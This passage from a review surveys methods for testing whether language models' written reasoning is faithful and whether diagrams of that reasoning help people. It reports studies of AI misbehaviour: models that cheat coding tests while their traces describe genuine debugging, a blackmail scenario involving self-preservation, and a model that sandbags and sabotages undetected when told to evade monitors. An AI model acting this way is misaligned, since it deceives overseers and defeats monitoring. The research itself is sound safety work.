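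To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues used science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four AI judges found an acknowledgement of the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's traces, compared with 54.3 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the blocking measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek-R1 higher. This may be because blocking the trace changes little when the prompt alone leads to the same answer, as is likely with a persuasive hint. Blocking would also change little on the clips problem if the model had memorised the answer. The validation is encouraging but weak, because a useless measure would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

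They then used the idea in training. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the trace's positions contribute directly to changes in the network's parameters. In one experiment, models had to repair faulty code, were rewarded for passing visible tests, and learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs. After ordinary training, their traces described genuine debugging. Models trained with CoT Gradient still cheated, but their traces usually included the list of outputs too.

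Results on competition maths were similar. Models trained with the new method followed wrong hints about as often as other models, but kept acknowledging them in their traces. A diagram of such a trace would be more informative, though the answer would be no more reliable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that gains from this kind of training on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others.

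### What supports a step and what the model used

The information-flow account treats the trace as a single block. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at the links between its steps, so their method comes closer to testing the arrows in a diagram. A language model first draws a semantic reasoning graph, which links each step to a smallest set of earlier steps that, with the question, is enough to derive it. These are much like the premises that PARC identifies. The method then measures how much information the solving model takes from those steps when it predicts the next one, and how much more it takes from the rest of the trace:

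$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

$D_2$ is the information from the supporting steps, and $D_1$ is the extra information from everything else the model has written.

In the clips trace, the step 48 + 24 = 72 is enough to support the final answer. Suppose this step gives the model 0.9 bits of information about the answer, and the other steps give it a further 0.1. The answer's unfaithfulness would then be 10 per cent. The check by 48 × 1.5 is not on the path to the answer, so any information the model uses to write it counts as inefficient.

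"Unfaithful" is a harsh word for some of what this measures. If the double-check made the model more confident in 72, that influence would count towards $D_1$, even though the check appears in the trace as a reason for confidence. The graph keeps only one sufficient set of supporting steps, so it leaves out a second, redundant argument.

The measure can also fail to detect when a model answers directly from the prompt. Every comparison keeps the question in the input, so a model that recalls 72 from the question alone takes almost no information from any step. Both $D_1$ and $D_2$ would be close to zero, and their ratio would mean little.

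Liu and colleagues tested the measure by giving models private information and telling them not to acknowledge it. In one test, they told Qwen3-30B that an expert endorsed its earlier answer. Unfaithfulness at the final answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent on competition maths and from 5.5 to 7.7 per cent on questions that combine several facts. In another, they supplied an outline of the intermediate goals. Unfaithfulness across the whole trace rose from 17.7 to 18.9 per cent on the maths and from 26.0 to 32.8 per cent on the multi-fact questions. Unfaithfulness rose where expected, but the rises on maths are small enough that a score for one trace would be hard to interpret.

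The scores were not consistently related to whether answers were correct. Inefficient steps were common, but removing them and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations. Training for faithfulness had modest effects. On the maths problems, Qwen3-4B's unfaithfulness started at 17.3 per cent. It rose to 19.8 per cent after ordinary training on the model's own correct answers, and to 18.3 per cent with the best of the new methods.

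These models also write short solutions, averaging about 600 tokens for Qwen3-30B on the maths problems. The method may work less well on the long traces of reasoning models, where drawing the graph is much harder.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A model can often answer an easy question without its trace. Nwadike and colleagues describe a limit on single passes that matters only for harder problems, which need written steps. They also suggest that a model that has seen 10,000 school arithmetic questions may solve the next one by recognising familiar patterns rather than by reasoning. The clips problem is therefore a poor guide to how much a trace matters on harder problems.

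In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring on the grounds that if a model needs written text as working memory for a complicated plan, some of the plan should be visible there. The text can be useful to a monitor without being a complete account of the computation. For example, if an agent writes that it will list the expected outputs to pass the tests, that sentence is useful evidence even if the trace omits much else. Emmons and colleagues (2025) report a supporting result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

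This is a good reply to the claim that unfaithful traces are worthless, but it supports heeding warnings more than it supports taking reassurance. A reader who sees a box for a plan to cheat has reason to investigate, but the absence of that box does not show that the model had no such plan. Even a model that needs to write to reach its answer may use the extra computation without putting its real reasons into words.

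What counts as a hard problem changes as models improve. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

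OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitors can see less in longer traces too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding significantly lower scores "across most output token lengths".

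A less revealing trace also makes other measurements harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model reasons about how OpenAI will grade or monitor it, but counts only reasoning that appears in the trace. If the rate fell in a later model, that model might be reasoning about grading and monitoring less often, or it might just be writing less of that reasoning down.

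The most direct test of a trace's value is whether it helps a monitor. Gema and colleagues tested how well two AI monitors could detect answers tailored to the user's preference, with and without the trace. GPT-4o mini did better with the trace whether the cue came from the user or a tool. The stronger monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, improved detectably only when the cue was in the user's message, so traces seem least helpful in the cases where the models disclose little.

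Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report this gain, along with how many harmful actions the monitor misses. They propose five indicators and found that each is already reported by at least one of the three leading developers, but no developer reports all five. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw traces, because nobody outside the developers can check the figures without those traces.

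### Making the graph produce the answer

Another approach makes the diagram part of the calculation. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, train models to write a graph that a program can run. For the clips problem, the graph might have boxes for 48 and 2, one that divides 48 by 2, and one that adds the result to 48. The program works through the boxes and returns 72. The arrows have an exact meaning because each one passes a number to an operation.

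The researchers trained four small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, first on example graphs and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model writes 16 attempts at each problem and earns rewards for a valid graph, a correct result and intermediate values that match a reference. The table compares the four models' accuracy with that of models trained to reason in ordinary text. The last column shows the results of an editing test on versions that also write their own answer after the graph. A model passes if its answer matches the graph's result both before and after someone edits the graph.

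| Dataset | Trained on written solutions (%) | Reinforcement learning, ordinary text (%) | Reinforcement learning, graphs (%) | Passed editing test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (altered school arithmetic) | 24 | 8 | 35 | 0 |
| iGSM (generated arithmetic) | 49 | 32 | 59 | 48.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40 | 61 | 19 | 40.2 |
| ProofWriter (proofs from given rules) | 48 | 10 | 61 | 52.4 |
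| Entailment (science proofs) | 4 | 0 | 13 | n/a |

Graphs gave the best accuracy on four of the five datasets, and the outputs were up to six times shorter than those from reinforcement learning on ordinary text. Graphs did much worse on MATH. Senatorov and colleagues partly blame memorisation, since they found signs that the models had seen many MATH problems before and could recall solutions written in ordinary language. The graph format probably also lowered accuracy, because many competition problems need algebra or case-by-case arguments that are hard to express with a few arithmetic operations.

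The editing test gives mixed support for the claim that the models rely on their graphs. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on MATH from 21.4 to 40.2 per cent, but the models still failed about half the time or more on every dataset, including 48 per cent of the time on ProofWriter. ProofWriter's answers are only true or false, so random guessing would pass about a quarter of the time.

GSM8k+ shows the direct route from prompt to answer especially clearly. It keeps the original word problems but changes what the arithmetic symbols mean, and the prompt explains the new meanings. If only the plus sign changed, so that *a* + *b* meant *a* + *b* − 2, the answer to the clips problem would be 70. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct new result 44.3 per cent of the time, but the answers it wrote after those graphs were correct only 0.2 per cent of the time. Of those answers, 42.0 per cent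 matched the answers to the original problems, because the model had answered from memory instead of using its graphs.

If the program's result is the final answer, this mismatch can't affect it. A user can then be certain that the graph produced the answer, which isn't possible with a diagram of an ordinary trace. How the model arrived at the graph is still unknown. The model could recall the answer 72 and then choose operations that lead to it, and the program would still run them.

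## Finding which written steps mattered

Few models write their reasoning as a graph that a program can run. For an ordinary trace, most of the tests in the previous section judge the reasoning as a whole, but someone reading a diagram often wants to know whether a single box, such as "Verification", mattered. Thought Anchors (Bogdan et al., 2025) presents three measures of how much each sentence in a trace mattered. One restarts the model's writing from different points in the trace and compares the answers. The other two use attention weights, grouped to show links between sentences instead of tokens. Because all three score the same sentences, a single diagram can show the written steps alongside measurements from inside the network.

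Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The traces were one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten MATH problems. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function, using the eight labels that ReasonDiag later adopted.

### Rewriting the trace from each sentence

Resampling scores a sentence in four steps:

1. Keep the question and everything the model wrote before the sentence, and delete the rest.
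2. Have the model continue from there 100 times. Each run puts a new sentence in the old one's place and goes on to its own answer.
3. Drop the runs whose new sentence means much the same as the old one. A program turns both sentences into vectors and keeps the run only if their similarity is below 0.8.
4. Compare the remaining answers with those from 100 runs that keep the original sentence.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by the same group, write this score, called counterfactual importance, as

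$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

where $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is a replacement with a different meaning, $A_{S_i}$ is the answer when the sentence stays, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer when it goes. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which Jia and colleagues also use in their test of completeness.

The numbers in this example are invented. The clips trace contains the sentence "I'll find May's sales and then add the two months". When the model keeps it, 90 of 100 runs reach 72 and the other 10 stop at 24. When the model replaces it, 55 of 100 reach 72 and 45 stop at 24. The sentence raises the chance of 72 by 35 percentage points. The KL divergence is 0.55 × log₂(0.55/0.90) + 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.10), or about 0.59 bits.

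With 100 runs on each side, the 35-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. But this assumes that all 100 replacements had a different meaning. The cut-off of 0.8 was the median similarity in the data, so about half the replacements are excluded. More are excluded for calculations, where the context leaves little choice about what to write next. If only ten replacements remained, the margin would be about 31 points.

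In one trace, the model works out how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct answer falls until the 13th sentence, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and then rises sharply. Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for that sentence, and in the two that lead to the right answer, the model sets out to convert the whole number. A cruder test, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses the sentence's importance because the model has not yet done the conversion.

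Across the 20 traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effects. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but had smaller effects on average, and self-checks also had small effects. A repeat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results for plans, doubts and calculations.

### Attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues measure attention between two sentences by averaging each head's attention weights over all pairs of tokens in them. For a trace of 150 sentences and 15,000 tokens, this reduces 112.5 million weights per head to 11,325 averages. They then calculate how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, leaving out its four nearest neighbours because heads tend to attend more to recent text.

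Some heads concentrate on a few sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues find them by kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}\right)^4$$

Here $x_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives, $\bar{x}$ is the average over the $n$ sentences, and $s$ is the standard deviation. If one of ten sentences receives more attention than the other nine, which receive equal amounts, the kurtosis is 8.1. If five receive one amount and the other five a smaller amount, it is 1. The overall amount of attention doesn't affect the result, so a head that gives one sentence 0.002 and the other nine 0.001 each also scores 8.1. A high score therefore shows that a head is selective, but not that it contributes much.

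Bogdan and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads receiver heads. In both models, these heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks. To test whether the model needs them, the team switched them off while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B worked on 32 MATH problems, then did the same with other heads, matched by layer as far as possible. Accuracy was 64.1 per cent with all 1,920 heads working. It fell to 48.8 per cent with 256 receiver heads off, and to 52.7 per cent with 256 other heads off. The gap was statistically significant only with 512 heads off, when accuracy was 27.7 per cent without receiver heads and 37.3 per cent without the others. Those 512 heads are more than a quarter of the total, so this is modest evidence that receiver heads have a special role.

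### Hiding a sentence from later ones

The third measure leaves the text unchanged but blocks all attention to one sentence. The program runs the trace through the model again and records how much the predicted tokens change in every later sentence. This gives a table of effects between pairs of sentences, which can be drawn as arrows. In the trace about bits, one strong link runs from the sentence that first expresses doubt about the 20 to the later statement that the answer is 19, and another runs from that statement to the question of why the two numbers differ.

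These arrows have a better basis than the ones in ReasonDiag, where a language model infers the links from the text. The free viewer for Thought Anchors draws a trace in this style, with larger circles for more important sentences and dashed lines for causal links. Its importance scores come from resampling. Resampling can also measure links by checking how often a later sentence still appears after an earlier one is removed.

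Blocking a sentence has the same two weaknesses as ablating single words. It gives the model an unnatural input, and later sentences may repeat what the blocked sentence contained.

### How well the three measures agree

In slides for *Thought Branches* (2026), the team reports that methods that look inside the network and methods that don't "converge on same sentences". The correlations in the original work are too low to support this. The average rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences was 0.22 when the effect was measured by resampling and 0.19 when it was measured by blocking. The correlation between the resampling and blocking measures was 0.20 to 0.34, depending on which pairs of sentences are included. The correlations were positive in nearly all the traces, so the measures have something in common, but a sentence ranked first by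 one measure could easily rank in the middle by another.

These methods can give different results partly because they measure different things. Resampling measures everything that follows from a sentence, including later steps that it leads the model to write. Blocking measures the sentence's direct effect on wording that is already fixed, and attention shows only which positions a head draws on. For example, receiver heads attend strongly to self-checks, but replacing self-checks changes few answers. If the double-check in the clips trace is typical, a picture based on attention would highlight it and one based on resampling would not.

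A sentence's position also affects its attention score. A sentence late in a trace shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidate their results, but their only correction was to leave out the nearest four sentences.

Even so, some later work uses attention alone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the sentences with the highest receiver-head scores as the thought anchors. Since the correlation between these scores and a sentence's effect on the answer is about 0.2, many of the chosen sentences may have had little effect.

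### Replications and objections in 2026

In a five-day project, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the measures to invented criminal cases in which a model has to choose between guilty and innocent. They resampled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 cases where its verdict varied from run to run. Some sentences again had an outsized effect, but most of these recalled facts of the case, which seems reasonable for a task that depends on weighing evidence.

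They also compared each sentence's importance with the average attention it received, and found a correlation of 0.23. Recent sentences received the most attention whether or not they mattered. Because the attention was averaged over heads, this comparison doesn't test receiver heads directly. JeaniceK and colleagues found receiver heads mostly in the later layers of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Bogdan and colleagues had used. They considered this consistent with the original work, but Bogdan and colleagues reported a trend towards later layers only for the Qwen model.

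When the researchers removed sentences to measure direct effects, one of the strongest long-range links joined two sentences that both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". The researchers suspect that induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier text, may explain such links. An arrow between two boxes could therefore mean only that the model reused some words.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that KL divergence measures any change in the distribution of answers, including changes among wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 100 runs reach the correct answer, 72, with or without a given sentence. With the sentence, 40 of the other runs answer 24 and 10 answer 96. Without it, 10 answer 24 and 40 answer 96. The divergence is 0.6 bits, as large as in the earlier example, although the chance of reaching 72 is unchanged.

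Du and colleagues instead use advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the chance that the model reaches a given answer when it continues from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that chance after step $a$ is added. The step's advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 in the invented example with no near-identical replacements. The study estimated advantages with 50 runs per step for three small Qwen3 models on 180 maths problems. It counted a step as consequential if the step very probably changed the chance of the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

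Such steps were rare, making up 1.8 per cent of all steps for Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off and even less with it on. They are also hard to recognise. In one geometry trace, the model wrote that it might have "made an error in the problem setup", and later that the error might be in "the coordinate assignment for point A". The two remarks look alike, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

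Language models that read the traces mostly failed to find the consequential steps. Du and colleagues scored them on how well they ranked these steps above the rest. On familiar types of problem, the best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data would allow. A model trained for the task did better, scoring about half the maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 per cent of it on traces that ended in a correct one. A diagram is therefore unreliable if a language model chose its "key steps" by reading the text.

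The kinds of step that mattered also differed from those in the original study. In Qwen3-1.7B's correct traces with thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt mattered most often. The studies don't contradict one another, because they used different models, tasks and definitions of a step. But together they give little reason to assume that a box labelled "Plan" mattered more than one labelled "Compute".

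### Steps the model would have written anyway

A step can score zero even when the model needs it. If you remove the sentence "48 / 2 = 24", a capable model will do the division again in the next sentence, and nearly every run will still reach 72. Du and colleagues defend a score of zero in such cases because the step adds no new information about where the model will end up. That is right for predicting the answer, but a small circle in a diagram doesn't mean that the model could have skipped the step.

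This affects easy problems most. Du and colleagues found fewer traces with any consequential step on GSM8K than on competition problems. With thinking mode on, 61 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's traces were more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point from the first step onwards, compared with 24 per cent with it off. They conclude that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The figures don't quite show this, because every run includes the reasoning the model goes on to write. The model may still need to write out the sums, even if it is very likely to get them right.

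Macar and colleagues deal with repetition by removing a sentence's content each time it comes back. They call the number of removals this takes resilience, and they measure importance only in runs where the content never returns. They tested this on a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair. Under the original measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. Under the new one, plans such as emailing Kyle had a clear effect, while statements about the model's own survival had almost none and disappeared after about one to four removals. A diagram of such a trace might well have shown self-preservation as the motive.

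But the remaining runs are a selected group. In the clips problem, a run that never mentions 24 has probably misread the question, so its wrong answer might come from the misreading as well as the missing step.

The source of a replacement sentence also affects the result. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the blackmail traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces barely changed how often the model blackmailed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point changed it far more, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The model often ignored or overrode text that did not fit its reasoning. Tests that insert handwritten mistakes into a trace, like some of Lanham and colleagues', may therefore underestimate how much the written reasoning matters.

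Some influences are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues took traces in which an unmentioned hint had changed the answer to a multiple-choice question. They removed the hint from the question and gave a model longer and longer portions of each trace. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually. Scoring one sentence at a time could miss such an influence, because no sentence contributes much. In a related experiment, Du and colleagues added a cue to questions about moral judgement, and the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. A diagram in which every circle is small may mean that the answer was settled in advance, that the model would have repeated any missing step, or that many sentences each had a slight effect.

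### Cheaper scores and graphs traced back from the answer

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace of 150 sentences needs 15,000 continuations, which add up to more than 110 million tokens if the trace is 15,000 tokens long. Du and colleagues left out traces of more than 600 steps for this reason. Resampling doesn't require access to the network's internals, but the user must be able to make the model continue from a partial trace. Providers that withhold or encrypt the reasoning don't allow this, so in practice all three measures need an open model.

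Other methods need less computation. AttriCoT, the main method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deletes each sentence in turn and measures how much less likely the later sentences become. The web page *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors* compares resampling scores with attention traced back from the answer. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong uses gradients to draw a graph over generated text.

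| Method | Work for a trace of 150 sentences | Compared with or tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 15,000 continuations | Receiver heads and blocking |
| Receiver heads | One pass through the model | Resampling, blocking, switching the heads off |
| Blocking | About 150 passes | Resampling, receiver heads, deleting top-ranked sentences |
| AttriCoT | About 150 passes, plus one per sentence of the question | Deleting top-ranked sentences |
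| Attention anchors | One pass | Resampling scores, by eye only |
| Gradient graph | One gradient calculation per token explained | No test reported |

The deletion test removes the sentences that a method ranks highest and measures how much less likely a later sentence becomes. On GSM8K traces from four models, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19 per cent higher than the better of two versions of Thought Anchors' blocking measure. The test favours AttriCoT, which also deletes sentences and measures the same probabilities, so larger gaps are more informative. A version that altered attention in only one layer scored 35 to 51 per cent of AttriCoT's result, and the best rankings by a prompted language model scored 43 to 71 per cent. The language model's lower scores fit Du and colleagues' finding that importance is hard to judge from the text.

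Attention anchors score individual tokens. The web page gives the formula as

$$\text{score} = A^{D} \cdot T$$

where $A$ is a table of attention weights averaged over all layers and heads, $D$ is the number of steps to trace back, and $T$ marks the answer tokens with a 1 and all others with a 0. Each entry of $A^D$ adds up the routes of $D$ steps between two tokens, much as attention rollout does. But rollout multiplies the layers' separate tables in order, while this method multiplies one averaged table by itself and so loses track of which layer did what.

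The printed formula also measures attention in the wrong direction. The page defines $A$ so that each row contains the weights a token gives to others. No earlier token can attend to the answer, so every reasoning token would score zero. Swapping the rows and columns of $A^D$ gives the score the page describes.

The choice of $D$ can change which token looks most important. Suppose an answer token gives 0.1 of its attention to token 1, 0.7 to token 2 and 0.2 to itself, and token 2 gives 0.6 to token 1 and 0.4 to itself. With one step, token 2 leads by 0.7 to 0.1. With two steps, token 1 leads by 0.54 to 0.42, and further steps move more of the score to the start of the text. The page displays its colours next to the Thought Anchors scores but doesn't calculate how well they match.

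The LessWrong post returns to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time analysing the text Qwen3-1.7B generates in response. The program uses gradients to estimate how much earlier tokens contributed to later ones, prunes the weak links and shows the rest as a graph. If the model writes "Texas" before answering "Austin", the word can appear as a point in the graph without the trained features that an attribution graph requires. The writer was surprised by how structured the graph looked, but pruning makes almost any graph look tidier, so this is weak evidence that the links are real. A better test would be to change "Texas" to "California" in the written reasoning and see whether the model answers "Sacramento", as Claude did when Lindsey and colleagues made the same swap inside the network.

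## Whether the pictures help people

An accurate diagram may still be of little use, or may help with one task and not another. Someone reading the clips trace might see that most of it comes after 72 first appears, yet miss the false statement about 1.5. They could also tell that 72 is right without reading the trace. Experiments on these tools measure three outcomes: how well people understand a trace, whether they find errors in it, and whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

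### Understanding the trace

Felder and colleagues tested ReTrace on 18 people from a university mailing list, 11 of them in computer science or engineering. Each person studied three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as plain text, one as nested blocks and one as a timeline. The pairing of trace and format varied from person to person, as did the order. In the three traces, the model solved the clips problem, counted the years between two events in a passage about a medieval war, and solved a logic puzzle about four houses. Participants answered nine questions about each trace, such as what the model's main strategy was and what share of its steps went to checking. There was no time limit.

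| Measure | Plain text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ways of checking identified (median) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Error in estimated share of checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Ease (median, 1 to 7, higher is easier) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
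| Workload (median, 0 to 100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| People who judged the answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |

ReTrace displays the share of checking on the screen, which may explain why the error dropped from 14.6 to 0.3 points. The shares for the clips and war traces were 65.3 and 88.3 per cent, so anyone who read those figures and dropped the decimals would be wrong by exactly 0.3 points. The reference shares also appear to come from Gemini's labels, so a person who repeated a labelling mistake would have scored well. The result for plain text is more interesting, because it suggests that people reading a raw trace have a poor sense of how much of it is checking.

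The strategy summaries are a better test of understanding. Two researchers scored them without knowing which layout the writer had used, and summaries written from either diagram scored higher than those written from plain text. However, Felder and colleagues do not report this difference as statistically significant, and the diagrams included Gemini's summary of each phase, which participants could paraphrase. One participant called the plain text "a book without chapters". The study did not test plain text with added headings and summaries, which might have helped as much as the diagrams did.

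The timeline did worst when people had to find the step where the model became confident. Four people using the diagrams chose a much earlier step than the reference answer, in the phase where the model first solves the problem. Their choice is defensible, because the model reaches its answer early in the trace and then keeps checking it.

Participants found the diagrams less effortful than plain text, but the difference in ease was significant only for the timeline, and the difference in workload was significant only for the nested blocks. Neither diagram saved a significant amount of time. Felder and colleagues suggest that people spent time exploring an unfamiliar display, or that clicking through it took up any time saved. Of the 18 participants, 17 still preferred a diagram to plain text, and 11 of those 17 preferred the nested blocks.

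Pang and colleagues compared Hippo's editable tree with reasoning shown as editable text. Sixteen people used both to think through dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents struggle with their finances. On seven-point scales, they rated the tree higher for making sense of the topics (6.44 against 5.19), awareness of the model's assumptions (6.25 against 4.69) and control (5.75 against 4.19). These ratings are people's impressions of their own understanding, and the study did not test whether they could name the assumptions they felt aware of.

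Hippo's questions to the user may explain some of the gain, because the text version had none. Every participant responded to the questions, but only four typed their own experiences or opinions into the plain text. One participant knew the text was editable but did not know where to start. Eleven of the 16 said they rarely or never read a model's reasoning in ordinary use, so getting them to engage with it is an achievement, regardless of how much the tree itself contributed.

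Li and colleagues say that ReasonGraph reduces cognitive load and makes errors easier to identify, but their evaluation gave people no task that could test either claim. Raters scored the tool from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including the website's appearance, the ease of installation and the elegance of the code. The averages ranged from 4.65 to 4.9. Li and colleagues do not say how many people took part, but every score for the four groups of raters is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit five people per group.

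Plain text also received scores on three of the six dimensions. It scored 1.65 for functionality, but visualisation was one of the criteria, so it was bound to score poorly. For usability it scored 4.7, against 4.75 for ReasonGraph.

### Finding errors

The best evidence that a diagram can help comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 125 students at two American universities checked ten solutions to GSM8K problems. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. The students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

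Each student used one of four interfaces. The first showed the solution as ordinary text, the second as text revealed one step at a time, the third as lines of simple code, and the fourth as a graph, with quantities in boxes and operations as links between them. The last three also kept the question in view, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Interface | Solutions judged correctly (%) | Faulty step located (%) | Seconds per solution |
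|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three interactive interfaces beat ordinary text on both kinds of accuracy. The differences among the three in judging solutions were not significant, so the experiment does not show that the graph was better than the colours, the list of numbers or the step-by-step display. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, although no pair of interfaces differed significantly. However, they print the same test statistic for time and both kinds of accuracy, which is probably a copying error.

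Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, more than the average in any group. Even so, graph readers were better at detecting errors. If text readers judged 73.5 per cent of solutions correctly, they missed between 18 and 29 per cent of the planted errors, depending on how they judged the one correct solution. Graph readers missed between 5 and 16 per cent. But with only one correct solution per student, the experiment is a poor test of whether the graph made people more likely to reject correct solutions.

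These graphs also kept the planted errors, because Zhou and colleagues drew all four versions from the same labelled solutions. Everyday diagrams lack this advantage, since a model's summary of a long trace may leave an error out.

ReasonDiag was designed for longer traces, and its evaluation is weaker. *When the Chain Breaks* describes interviews with 16 people who used the tool on two traces containing errors. One of them, a mathematics student, found the origin of an error in a 97-step calculation by clicking on the final answer and following the red links back to their source. The model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but had not reduced the digit there.

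Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, 6.00 for judging correctness, and 5.44 for how clearly the overview shows errors spreading. The study had no comparison group, so the claim that the tool helps "compared to reading plain texts alone" depends on participants' impressions. There were complaints about crossing lines, and one participant found that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning.

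Most of ReasonDiag's error flags are false alarms, so its value depends on whether people dismiss those and keep the correct flags, which ratings don't measure.

### Judging whether the answer is right

Felder and colleagues found that diagrams did not make people more accurate at judging answers. Accuracy was 94.4 per cent with plain text, 94.4 with nested blocks and 88.9 with the timeline, a difference of one person. They attributed the high scores to easy questions. Most adults can add 48 and 24 without help, so a diagram could hardly improve on plain text.

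Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave readers harder cases. Eighty people recruited online checked answers by Llama 3.3 70B to four GSM8K problems. Two answers were right, and two contained errors the model itself had made. Of the participants, 37 saw a structured trace of self-contained steps with clickable references to earlier steps, and 43 saw an ordinary chain of thought.

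The structured group gave higher ratings for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 68 per cent in the other group. People who spotted a mistake could write feedback for the model to use in a second attempt. This led to a correct answer 36 per cent of the time in the structured group and 60 per cent in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant.

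The correction rates cover only the people who recognised at least one mistake. These were 13 of the 37 people in the structured group (35 per cent) and 24 of the 43 in the other (56 per cent). The 21-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points, so it may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that structure helped people notice mistakes.

Length may be part of the reason. In Schröppel's tests of the model, structured traces averaged about 1,090 tokens and ordinary ones 345, because each structured step repeated the information needed to check it. The two groups in Schröppel's study also saw different responses from the model, and some mistakes may have been harder to spot. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the four interfaces presented the same solution.

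Both studies used grade-school arithmetic, but they reached different results on accuracy. The structured trace reliably improved only how useful people thought it was. High usefulness ratings, like those for ReasonGraph and ReasonDiag, are therefore poor evidence that people are making better decisions.

### Viewers for agent runs

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can search the web, edit files or run commands. Its log mixes reasoning with actions and their results, and can cover hours of work. Several new viewers draw these logs as trees, timelines or graphs.

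Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested a tool called VibeTrace on 20 people who had used coding agents. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, such as where an error occurred and what caused it. They saw half of the excerpts in VibeTrace and half in the ordinary log of OpenCode, the agent program VibeTrace is built on. They answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, taking 44.0 seconds on average, compared with 76 per cent and 99.7 seconds with the log.

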